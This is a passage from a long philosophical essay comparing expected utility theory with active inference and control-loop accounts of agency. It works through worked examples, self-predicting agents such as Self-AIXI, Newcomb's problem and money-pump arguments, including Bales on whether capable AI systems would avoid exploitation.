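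In the first version, from a 2022 book chapter by Sajid and colleagues, the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered it. The chapter describes the expected utility agent as indifferent between going to the cue and staying in the middle, so it performs badly, while the active inference agent goes to the cue. Kuhn objects that a properly specified maximiser would also go to the cue. Entering an arm blindly gives an even chance of +1 or −1, so the expected reward is 0, whereas reading the cue first and then entering the correct arm gives a certain reward of 1. The chapter's maximiser performed badly because it wasn't allowed to plan around what it would learn from the cue.

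In the second version, from *Active inference as a model of agency* (2024), the agent can leave a wrong arm. A blind guess now earns a total of 2 if it is right, and 0 if it is wrong and the agent uses its second move to switch arms. The average is 1, the same as for reading the cue first, so an agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between the two. The 2024 paper counts this against expected utility, on the grounds that agents should avoid risk and seek information. Kuhn replies that economists have long represented risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as rewards grow. If utility is the square root of the total reward, the expected utility is 0.71 for guessing and 1 for reading the cue first.

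So neither maze shows that active inference can explain something that expected utility can't. Kuhn then offers his own example, meant to favour expected utility. A paraglider can try to climb one of two mountains, and if she fails, she ends up in the chasm between them. The first mountain is 1 km high, and she has a 60% chance of reaching the top. The second is 1.5 km high, and her chance is 40%. The expected height is 0.6 km for both. If her utility is the square root of the height, her expected utility is 0.60 for the first mountain and 0.49 for the second, so she takes the safer climb, whereas the active inference agent is indifferent between the two.

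This indifference depends on how Kuhn builds the preferences. He makes the preference for each place proportional to the exponential of its height. Both climbs have the same entropy, 0.67, because each has a 60/40 split between two outcomes. If we build the preferences from the square root of the height instead, the entropies still cancel, and the active inference agent takes the safer climb too. Kuhn recognises that the two theories would agree if active inference let each agent have its own utility function, but he doubts that this fits active inference's physicalist philosophy. That may be a problem for the philosophy but matters little for the models, since modellers already give their agents preferences such as red over blue.

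The objection becomes more serious if we add a third mountain, 1.2 km high, whose top the paraglider is certain to reach. With preferences built from the raw heights, and leaving out a constant that all the climbs share, G is −1.2 for this mountain and −0.6 − 0.67 = −1.27 for the first. The agent minimises G, so it gives up a certain flight from 1.2 km for a 60% chance of a flight from 1 km and a 40% chance of the chasm, even though it prefers the 1.2 km flight to both of these outcomes.

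If we measure the heights in metres, the certain climb scores −1,200 and the first mountain about −600.7, so the agent switches to the certain climb. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't affect choices in expected utility theory, but the scale matters in active inference because it determines how much reward an agent will give up for an unpredictable outcome. Someone who builds a preference distribution from rewards therefore has to decide how much reward unpredictability is worth, as well as which outcomes are better.

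Kuhn also looks for assumptions that would make the two theories equivalent, and finds them in a theory of limited deliberation. An agent starts with a default distribution P over what will happen and deliberates its way to a new distribution Q. Deliberation has a cost, which grows with the distance between the two. The agent maximises

expected utility under Q − (1/β) × distance of Q from P

The best Q is proportional to P × exp(β × utility). A small β penalises deliberation heavily and keeps the agent close to its default, P. Kuhn uses this Q as the agent's preference distribution and shows that, in fully observed problems, the agent then makes the same choices as an active inference agent with those preferences.

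The equivalence is not quite exact when part of the world is hidden. The agent with limited deliberation minimises only the risk, which is G minus the ambiguity. At the fork, it would find the clear sign and the faded sign equally good, since both have a risk of 0.693. The derivation also needs more than a limit on deliberation. The best Q normally depends on the action, but Kuhn assumes a single preference distribution for all actions, as active inference does. So he has shown how to derive active inference from expected utility with added assumptions, but limited deliberation alone gives an agent no obvious reason to adopt them.

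### What information is worth

Active inference might still be a good approximation to expected utility theory for agents that have to find things out. Decision theorists measure the *value of information* by how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it acts. If the walker has to decide now, her best option is to leave the mushroom, with an expected utility of −1. If a field guide could tell her the species for certain, she would eat it if it was a paddy straw and leave it if it was a death cap, with an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The guide is worth the difference to her, 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6.

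Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares three planners in problems where part of the world is hidden. The *Bayes-optimal* planner takes into account that future observations will change its beliefs and that it can act on the new ones. A naive planner updates its beliefs as it goes along, but always plans as if it would never observe anything again. The active inference planner forecasts the future in the same way as the naive one, but it also gets a bonus for information gain. Wei concludes that this bonus partly makes up for the naive planner's mistake, so that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. (He works at the research lab of VERSES, a company with a commercial stake in active inference.)

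The evidence for this is a pair of upper limits on how much reward each planner loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one:

naive loss ≤ a + (C + 1) × γ × M × I/(1 − γ)²

active inference loss ≤ the same limit − (C + 1) × I/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and M is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. I is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy. C caps how much more often a planner meets any situation than the Bayes-optimal planner does, and *a* is a term that appears in both limits.

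Suppose γ is 0.9, M is 1, and C and I have the smallest values the theorem allows, 1 and 2. If we leave out *a*, the limit is 360 for the naive planner and 320 for the active inference planner. But if no reward or penalty is larger than 1, an agent's discounted total must be between −10 and 10, so no planner can lose more than 20. Both limits are therefore too loose to show how well the planners do. Even with tighter limits, a lower maximum loss wouldn't prove a lower actual loss. Wei calls the limits conservative.

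The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Every step has to provide an information gain of at least 2, which is more than an agent gets from learning which of seven equally likely possibilities is true. The preferences have to make the reward from a new observation outweigh the drawback of having less information left to gather. Wei also assumes that, by one measure of how good their choices are, the active inference planner is at least as close to the Bayes-optimal planner as the naive planner is. He has a reason to expect this, since the bonus encourages the planner to seek information, but it is part of what a comparison should establish.

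A more basic difficulty is that information gain doesn't depend on what the information is for. Learning the mushroom's species would give the walker an information gain of 0.50. Learning whether the number of gills under its cap is odd or even would give her 0.69 if she had no idea beforehand, though the answer is useless to her. An agent that treats both as hidden states would get a larger bonus for counting the gills. Wei recognises that information can distract an agent like this, and recommends making the preferences sharp enough for reward to outweigh information gain. If the rewards are multiplied by λ, the relative weight of information gain is 1/λ, which approaches zero as λ grows without limit.

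The bonus plays a different role in sophisticated inference. Because this method already plans for what the agent will observe, its forecasts of reward include the value of information, as the Bayes-optimal planner's do. Wei points out that it also adds information gain, so it no longer approximates that planner in the same way. For an agent that plans this well, the bonus can never increase expected reward and may reduce it.

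## Can an agent treat its own action as a prediction and still choose it?

Suppose a deterministic chess program is about to move its knight. Given its code and the position on the board, it can't do anything else. Before moving, though, it works out what would happen if it moved its queen instead. Taken literally, this assumes something impossible, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such assumptions *counterpossibles*. Every decision table that a deterministic agent uses contains them, since only one row describes what the agent will do.

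One reply is that the program hasn't yet worked out which move it will make. None of its results so far exclude the queen move, so it can explore the consequences without contradiction. Another reply is that evaluating moves is part of how the program selects one. A program that never evaluated queen moves would be a different program and would sometimes play worse.

Both replies seem right, but they don't explain how to work out the consequences of an act that won't happen. In chess, the rules determine the position that follows each legal move, so the program can ignore everything else, including its own code. Outside chess, someone has to decide which facts to hold fixed. When the walker imagines eating her mushroom, she should hold its species fixed but not the contents of her stomach.

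In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher argues that choice can be entirely mechanical. He contrasts machines that follow fixed rules, each linking a situation to an action, with *choice machines*, which compare their options. On this view, the knight move is still a choice even though an observer could have predicted it from the code. The prediction would be true because the comparison favours the knight.

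A choice machine needs a reliable way to work out what would follow from each action, and Soares and Fallenstein show that logical proof alone can give the wrong answer. In their example, an agent can pick High, Medium or Low, with outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code is a single line that always picks Low. A separate program evaluates the options by searching for proofs of statements such as "if the agent picks High, the outcome is worth 3". It starts with the best outcome and recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. From the agent's code, the program can prove that the agent doesn't pick Medium. Classical logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false, so the program can also prove that if the agent picks Medium, the outcome is worth 3. If it tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

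This can't happen when the agent uses the same procedure to evaluate its own choice, provided that arithmetic is consistent. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't take some action. It could then "prove" that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it takes the action it had ruled out, that is a contradiction. If it takes a different one, it really does get the best outcome. So the agent can't prove in advance that it won't take an action, unless it gets the best outcome anyway. This makes the first reply to the puzzle more precise, at least for this agent. But the procedure needs a computer that can always tell whether a proof exists, which is impossible, and it doesn't cover chance events. Soares and Fallenstein regard the general problem as unsolved.

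### A prediction that always comes true

An agent that can be uncertain about its own act could predict the act and then carry it out, but this can leave its utilities out of the choice. Suppose the walker follows the rule "do whatever you think you are most likely to do". She eats the mushroom if she starts with a credence of 0.6 that she will, and leaves it if she starts with 0.4. Her prediction is correct in both cases, whatever her utilities are. If someone she trusts told her that she was about to eat the mushroom, that alone could make her do it.

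Prediction can't select an act here because any act the agent predicts for itself would make the prediction accurate. A participant in an online discussion compared such an agent to a calculator that answers "2 + 2" with "whatever I output for 2 + 2". Any output would make that answer true, even though the sum has only one correct answer.

The objection doesn't apply to an agent that compares its options and then predicts that it will take the best one. An active inference agent that scores its policies does this, because the scores determine its prediction.

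### Credences about one's own choice

The walker can estimate how likely she is to pick mushrooms next week. Philosophers disagree about whether she can have a credence about what she will do now, while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued against such credences, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek have defended them.

One argument against having credences about one's own choices is based on betting. If someone would pay up to £7 for a bet that returns £10 if it rains, her credence in rain is roughly 0.7. Now suppose she is choosing between a curry house and a noodle bar, and prefers the noodles by an amount worth £2 to her. A friend offers her a bet that returns £10 if she goes to the curry house. She should pay up to £8 for it, because she can buy the bet and then win it by going there. This doesn't mean she had a credence of 0.8 that she would have had curry, because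 without the bet she would have had noodles.

A defender can answer that the agent has this credence before any bet is offered, and that betting is a bad way to measure it because offering the bet changes it.

Levi also argued that predicting one's own choice can remove options. If an agent is certain that she won't take an act, it is no longer a serious possibility for her. An agent who knew her own preferences and was certain that she would choose rationally could therefore rule out every inferior act before deliberating, and would have nothing left to deliberate about. This seems a good argument against being certain of one's own choice, but an agent with a credence of 0.6 that she will take one act still has other options open.

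But credences about one's acts seem to follow from other credences. Suppose the diner thinks she has a 90% chance of meeting her brother if she goes to the curry house, a 20% chance if she doesn't, and a 55% chance overall. By the rules of probability, her credence that she will go to the curry house must be 50%. Someone who denies that she has such a credence has to say that, until she decides, she also has no overall credence about meeting her brother or about anything else that depends on her choice.

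Jeffrey's decision theory, which weights outcomes by their probability given the act, raises a similar issue. The usual definition of that probability is

P(state given act) = P(state and act)/P(act)

so it requires a probability for the act, and it is undefined if that probability is zero. Opponents can avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic rather than defining them by division.

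Joyce's defence relies on such beliefs being able to make themselves true. An agent deciding to have noodles may come to believe, without first collecting evidence about her habits, that she will have them, because the decision makes the belief correct. Yang Liu and Huw Price think that part of the dispute is only about terminology, but that the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction has a valid core. Whichever side is right, her credence that she will have noodles can't be her reason for choosing them. If she has noodles *because* she was 60% sure that she would, she is following the rule that makes every prediction come true.

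### Learning that one acts and making oneself act

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between *observing* an event and *intervening* to cause it. In his causal graphs, arrows run from causes to effects. Observing an event gives us evidence about both its causes and its effects. To calculate the result of an intervention, we cut every arrow that leads into the act, set the act to the value we want, and follow the arrows that lead out of it.

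The two calculations often agree, as they do about living on Thoma's boat if moving aboard makes it more likely to be seaworthy only because the owner then looks after it. They disagree in *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice she makes.

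| | Opaque box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Her act counts as evidence | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Her act counts as an intervention | p × $1 million | p × $1 million + $1,000 |

Here p is her credence that the million is in the opaque box, and an intervention doesn't change p because the predictor has already acted. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the opaque box, because taking it alone would be evidence that it contains the million. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both boxes, because she gets an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

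Soares and Fallenstein discuss a version that needs no extraordinary predictor. Two identical deterministic programs must each cooperate or defect, and each knows the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. By the causal calculation, if the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the program defects. But the programs can't act differently from each other, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each.

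Many decision theorists accept that defecting is rational here. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and suggest intervening on the output of the shared algorithm, so that both programs change together. They admit that this is hard to formalise, since an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even in a program written in a different language. The problem also arises with an imperfect copy. If the other program matches the agent's act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the evidential calculation gives 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. With these payoffs, it favours cooperating whenever the two acts match more than 75% of the time.

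An agent that represents its own act as an uncertain event has to decide what it could infer from learning that the act occurred. Engineers usually avoid this question. Gottwald and Braun explain that a modeller can treat actions either as parameters set from outside the model or as random variables within it. A thermostat's designer takes the first approach, so her model contains a forecast for each amount of heat but no probability that the thermostat will supply that amount.

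### The cost of assuming success

If a designer treats actions as random variables, she can plan with standard methods of inference. In this approach, called *control as inference*, she adds a variable for success to the model, assumes that success occurred, and infers which action probably led to it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews the approach and explains a mistake it can lead to.

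Suppose a safe option pays 2, and a risky one pays 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The expected payoffs are 2 and 1.6, so a maximiser of expected payoff plays safe. In the standard model, the probability of success is e raised to the power of the payoff. To keep these probabilities at or below 1, we can first subtract the highest payoff, 4, from every payoff, which doesn't affect the comparison:

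P(success given safe) = e⁻² ≈ 0.135

P(success given risky) = 0.4 × e⁰ + 0.6 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.411

If the two options were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the risky one given success is 0.411/(0.411 + 0.135), or about 75%. An agent that samples its action from this distribution therefore takes the risky option about three times out of four.

Assuming success changes the agent's beliefs about its luck as well as about its action. Given that it gambled and succeeded, the probability that the gamble paid off is 0.4/0.411, or about 97%, though the real chance is only 40%. Levine describes such an agent as assuming it has some control over how the world responds to it.

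His correction holds the odds at their true values and allows the inference to change only the action. The probability of each action is then proportional to e raised to the power of its *expected* payoff, so the agent gambles about 40% of the time. It still gambles sometimes because the corrected method maximises expected payoff plus the entropy of the agent's own choice, which rewards it for acting unpredictably. Multiplying all the payoffs by a constant makes the entropy matter less or more:

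| Payoffs multiplied by | Gambles if it assumes success | Gambles if the odds are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 2 | 96% | 31% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 2% |

As the multiplier grows, the corrected agent approaches a maximiser of expected payoff, while the uncorrected one becomes almost certain to gamble.

The mistake comes from how the model turns payoffs into probabilities of success. The uncorrected agent ranks actions by the average of e raised to the power of the payoff, which is the expected utility of a risk-seeking agent. If the probability of success were instead a quarter of the payoff, it would be 0.5 for the safe option and 0.4 for the risky one, and inference would select the safe one. The exponential form is convenient over many steps because multiplying the probabilities of success at each step corresponds to adding the payoffs. With either form,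 the designer still has to supply the utilities.

### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A different mistake can arise when a model learns to act by predicting an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model that learns from the expert's games correctly infers that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

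Now the model has to play without information about where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open either box with probability 0.5, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, whichever box it picked. But as Ortega and colleagues write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." If the model instead treats its pick as an intervention, it cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, and the probability stays at 0.5.

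They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the learner starts with no idea which arm is best and happens to pull arm 3. Its credence that arm 3 is the best one then depends on how it treats its own pull:

| | Own pull as evidence | Own pull as an intervention |
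|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After no payout | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After a payout | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The deluded learner's credence in arm 3 rises from 0.20 to 0.33 even when it pulls that arm and wins nothing. It counts the pull as six-to-one evidence for arm 3 over any other arm, and the missing payout as only three-to-one evidence against it. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues report for this learner, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, though arm 1 was the best. It settled on arm 1 in another run and mostly stayed with arm 2 in the third. In all three runs where the learner treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly on arm 1. These six short runs illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

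The corrected learner uses *Thompson sampling*. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and then does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It never compares the arms' payoffs. Prediction can replace that comparison here only because the expert's behaviour already reflects which arm is best.

Ortega had argued in his doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010), that an agent should update its beliefs differently after its own actions than after its observations. The 2021 paper applies this idea to sequence models, including language models, which receive their own earlier words as part of their input. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food chatbot claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it and it agrees, but when the customer asks again, it repeats the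 mistake because it has taken its own earlier claim as evidence about the menu.

Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that avoids this. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes an action of its own. The expert reveals what she would have done in that situation, and training penalises the model for giving her action a low probability. The method requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough in general, because they don't include what the expert would have done after an action she never took. In 2021, they called learning from recordings alone an open problem. They also point out that the delusion hardly matters when the observations reveal the hidden facts, as they would if the boxes were transparent.

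The example with the boxes doesn't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem. The model goes wrong because it applies a correlation between the *expert's* choice and the prize to its own choice, which is random. An evidential decision theorist who knew she was guessing would also give the prize a probability of 0.5 after her pick. The twin programs are different because each program's act is a reliable sign of what the other will do.

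### Agents that predict themselves

Some recent theory gives self-prediction a larger role. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the greatest expected reward. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all its possible sequences of actions. It still chooses its present action by comparing options, using these predictions to estimate what each would lead to and taking the best one.

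A self-fulfilling prediction about a later act can still lead to a bad choice now. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now or open a door. Behind the door, a left button gives 10 and a right button gives nothing. If the agent expects to press the left button with probability 0.4, it values the door at 4 and takes the 5. If it did open the door, it would compare the buttons and press the left one, and after enough such experiences it would value the door above the 5. But an agent that never opens the door never learns this.

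Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's value converges to that of AIXI, but only under extra assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call these assumptions ad hoc and apply a different proof, which they developed for their own agent. That agent predicts the total reward that would follow each available action, without simulating the environment, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Occasionally it acts at random, which in the example would sometimes take it through the door.

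They prove that their agent's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable, if its settings are right and its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards. They also show that their method gives a similar guarantee for Self-AIXI without the ad hoc assumptions. Both guarantees concern the long run, so neither limits how badly the agent might do early on.

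The requirement that the hypotheses include the truth is called a *grain of truth*. It is hard to satisfy when an agent predicts itself, because its behaviour depends on its hypotheses, and adding its current policy to them may change that policy. For example, if a program predicts which of two acts it will take and then does the other, neither definite prediction can be right. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) with a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle's answers can be random, so this program can correctly assign each act a probability of 0.5. They use the oracle to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent, which answers a question that Catt and colleagues had left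 open. A computer could approximate the agent ever more closely, but nobody could tell how close the approximation was at any given time.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends self-prediction to situations with several agents. Most models of a rational agent include beliefs about its environment but not about itself. The paper's *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they predict their own actions together with what they will observe. An embedded agent can therefore learn about other agents from its own behaviour, which makes sense if the agents are similar, for example because developers built them from the same base model. It reasons evidentially, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

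Meulemans and colleagues prove that if embedded agents' beliefs have a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, since an agent's beliefs can still be wrong about what would follow from acts it never takes. Proving that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

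They also prove that an agent that gives simpler universes more weight will start out expecting some correlation between its own policy and its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Such an agent would therefore treat its own action as evidence about other agents. But the others may still not be similar, and an agent that overestimated the similarity could cooperate with a program that defects.

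Even these agents don't act on self-prediction alone. Meulemans and colleagues combine the predictions with planning, or with a policy trained to reproduce the results of planning. A planning agent predicts what it would observe and do after each available action, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

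## Does a control-loop description keep the standard of rational choice?

Someone who could predict everything the walker did from her control loops might still not know whether she chose well. Judging choices is one of decision theory's three jobs, along with guiding them and explaining or predicting them. In his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that no version of the theory can do all three. Buchak (2009), in a review also titled *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds this mostly convincing. She is less convinced by his further claim that the jobs are so closely linked that no version can do even one. If Bermúdez is even partly right, decision theory may not do all three jobs well either, so a fair comparison has to take them one at a time.

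Control loops explain some things better than decision theory does, including how someone can stick to a resolution. To illustrate a problem that Bermúdez discusses, Buchak describes someone who would like to go to a bar without drinking, but knows that she will want a drink once she is there. She could stay at home, or go and stick to a resolution not to drink. Bermúdez doubts that decision theory can guide her to stick to it, because at the bar only her present preferences give her reasons to act. If she now prefers to honour her resolution, she isn't deferring to the past, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see what would motivate her. A control theorist can say that a higher loop has set a reference value of no drinks, and that the bar is a disturbance which the loop resists. But if the tap water turned out to be contaminated and beer were the only safe drink, she should abandon the resolution,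 so the loop would need some way to distinguish a temptation from a good reason to drink.

"Keep the car in the lane" is much better advice for a driver in a gusty wind than a table of possible wheel angles. But this kind of advice doesn't help someone choose between gambles.

Explaining choices can also conflict with judging them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described in terms of deaths, most would rather take a one-in-three chance that nobody dies than let 400 die for certain. A theory has to treat the two descriptions differently to predict people's choices, but should presumably treat them alike to judge those choices. A control theorist might suppose that the wording changes which quantity people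 control, the number saved or the number lost. Each loop would then be working properly, and the reversal wouldn't count as a mistake.

### The broken thermometer

The room described earlier loses 2 degrees at every step, and its thermostat has a target of 20 degrees and a gain of 0.5. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 16 degrees during a heatwave, the heater adds 2 degrees at every step, exactly what the room loses. A room at 30 degrees therefore stays at 30, and we call the thermostat faulty.

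Now suppose that a gardener looks after a greenhouse of orchids from her office, using a thermometer that has been reliable for years. It sticks at 16 while the greenhouse is really at 30. She turns on the heating, and the orchids die. She had the same reading as the thermostat, responded in the same way and got an equally bad result. But she was unlucky, and we wouldn't call her irrational. With invented figures for the number of orchids she would lose, her decision looks like this:

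| | Greenhouse cold | Greenhouse hot |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 0 | 100 |
| Heating off | 20 | 0 |

If her evidence supports a credence of 0.99 that the greenhouse is cold, she can expect to lose 1 orchid with the heating on and 19.8 with it off, so she was right to turn it on. But suppose she had noticed that the reading hadn't changed for three days, and her evidence then supported a credence of only 0.5. She could then expect to lose 50 with the heating on and 10 with it off, so turning it on would have been foolish.

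In both versions the thermometer reads 16, the heating comes on and the orchids die. A control theorist can distinguish the error the system registers, 4 degrees too cold, from the real error, 10 degrees too hot. This shows that the thermometer is at fault, but not whether the gardener was right to trust it.

To judge that, we need to know how probable her evidence made each temperature, what each action would have led to, and how bad each result would have been. Predictive processing can supply part of this, because it gives each sensor a precision, but it doesn't supply the losses of 100 and 20. Given those losses, she should turn on the heating whenever her evidence makes it more than about 83% likely that the greenhouse is cold.

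She doesn't have to do this calculation herself. A device that lowered its confidence when a reading stopped changing, and turned on the heating above 83%, would meet the same standard without comparing anything. So we can apply the standard to a system that doesn't choose, but only by attributing to it much the same beliefs, values and alternatives we would put in a decision table. For a device, the values would normally be its owner's.

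In another sense of "ought", the gardener ought to have left the heating off. Schwarz notes that objective consequentialists, who judge acts by what would actually result from them, use an "ought" that depends on all the facts, known and unknown. A control description based on the real error is close to this standard. Bermúdez objects that nobody can follow such standards, and the rule "turn on the heating if the greenhouse is really cold" is useless to someone who has only a thermometer. Buchak sees two ways out. We could judge people only by what they do with the facts available to them, or we could accept that a theory can be used to judge a choice even if it can't guide it. She prefers the second, but only the first gives the verdict we wanted about the gardener.

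### Sure losses

The best-known argument for maximising expected utility starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's representation theorem, that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks prospects as if by expected utility. The axioms are completeness (she can compare any two prospects), transitivity, independence and continuity. Proponents add that someone who violates an axiom will accept a series of trades, called a *money pump*, that is certain to leave her worse off. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this argument as a way of predicting how very capable AI systems would behave, and rejects it in its simple form.

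The simplest money-pump argument is the one for transitivity. A trader with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She ends up with an apple, as she began, but is three pence poorer, and if her preferences stay the same she will make the same trades again.

A machine with one fixed rule for each fruit would lose its pennies in the same way as the trader, without comparing anything. But this loss is bad only if the pennies matter to the machine or its owner. Similarly, when Powers's heater and air conditioner both run at full power and cancel each other out, switching both off would leave the room at the same temperature and save the fuel. Whoever pays the bill loses money, although neither machine represents the cost of fuel.

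The active inference agent that preferred a lottery to its best prize, and so violated independence, can also lose money. Suppose it has A, which it prefers to B. It pays a small fee to swap A for a sealed box that contains A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If it finds B, it pays a second fee to swap B for A. Either way, it ends up with A and less money. An agent could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but only by working out where different sequences of trades lead. An agent with orderly preferences would avoid the loss without looking ahead.

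Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, as Bales points out. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough risk of something bad can be worth taking for something better. The device that compared only worst cases violates it, because it never risks a larger error for the sake of a smaller one, however small the risk. This is a terrible policy in most circumstances, but it doesn't involve a guaranteed loss, since the larger error might have happened. The argument from sure losses therefore can't condemn the device. (Elliott Thornley has argued that there is no money pump for completeness either, at least for AI systems, though Bales suspects that there is.)

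Even where a money pump exists, an agent may have little reason to worry about it. Someone would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are cyclic. Boards like this survive in fiercely competitive markets. Complete consistency also takes computing power that an agent could use for something more valuable. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation might move capable systems closer to maximising expected utility without making them do so fully.

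Consistency is also poor evidence of sophisticated choice. A thermostat with a single target can hardly have circular preferences about temperature. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because more complicated preferences leave more room for inconsistency.

A deeper problem is that any behaviour, like the thermostat's, maximises some utility function. If the trader wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, she got everything she wanted for three pence. To call her trades a loss, we need to know, independently of the trades, what she wants. The argument therefore doesn't need a chooser, but we can't use it to show that behaviour is irrational from the pattern of behaviour alone. This is awkward for the as-if reading, which relies only on that pattern.

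Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, argues that if people may care about anything at all, an outcome has to include everything they care about, possibly including how they came by it. For someone who hates going back on a trade, the apple at the end isn't the same outcome as the apple at the start, so the money pump never returns her to where she began. He suggests starting instead with a person who cares only about having as much money as possible, since money pumps might show that she should maximise expected utility. If a single rule connects beliefs and desires with choice for everyone, expected utility maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that gives the right result for her. He offers this argument only as a sketch. It assumes an agent with beliefs and desires, so anyone applying it to a control loop would first have to show that the loop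 has them.

### The disappearing agent

A control-loop description may seem to leave out the person whose choice we are judging. The same complaint applies to the usual philosophical account of action, on which a movement is an intentional action if the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, David Velleman objected in 1992 that an agent can disown the states that cause her behaviour. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Powers's man who wants to be both nice and strong might be an example. His wish to seem strong makes him produce a cutting remark, which he may afterwards feel escaped him.

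Velleman proposed that a mental state, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, could play the agent's part because she can't disown it. In a later book, *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he argues that action as such has an aim, which determines what counts as success in acting. A control theorist could try to treat this aim as a reference value at the top of the hierarchy. But the loop would then need a measure of how well an act accords with the agent's reasons, and decision theorists propose expected utility as that measure.

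The philosopher Alfred Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. On his view, the agent is just the human being who acts. The man who made the cutting remark did take part in his action, though defectively. This seems right, since a person still exists when we describe the mechanisms she is made of.

Ismael (2014), in *On Being Someone*, also identifies the agent with the whole system, but only if it has the right organisation. She contrasts *self-organising* systems with *self-governing* ones. In a self-organising system such as a termite colony, each termite responds to what is around it, and the colony looks coordinated although nothing directs it. A centrally commanded army is self-governing because it brings together information from many places and uses it to make decisions that direct its parts. A democratic government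 is the machinery by which people form and carry out a collective will, not a separate being that imposes its will on them. Ismael thinks that deliberation does something similar for a person, so a neuroscientist who looks for a small commander among the neurons is looking for the wrong thing and won't find one.

She accepts that a great deal of human behaviour is self-organising, including the heartbeat and much of balance and walking. On her account, practised routines still count as things we do because we can bring them under deliberate control. The walker brushes her teeth without deliberating, but she could stop and reconsider. She has no such control over how her white blood cells respond to a cut.

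This restores the agent without adding anything to the brain, but it doesn't replace the decision theorist's picture. In Ismael's self-governing system, the decision procedure weighs competing drives and appetites, and the good of the whole system is a term in a utility calculation. Powers's hierarchy has the top-down regulation she requires, but to be self-governing in her sense it would also have to bring its information together and weigh conflicting goals against each other, two things the heater and the air conditioner don't do.

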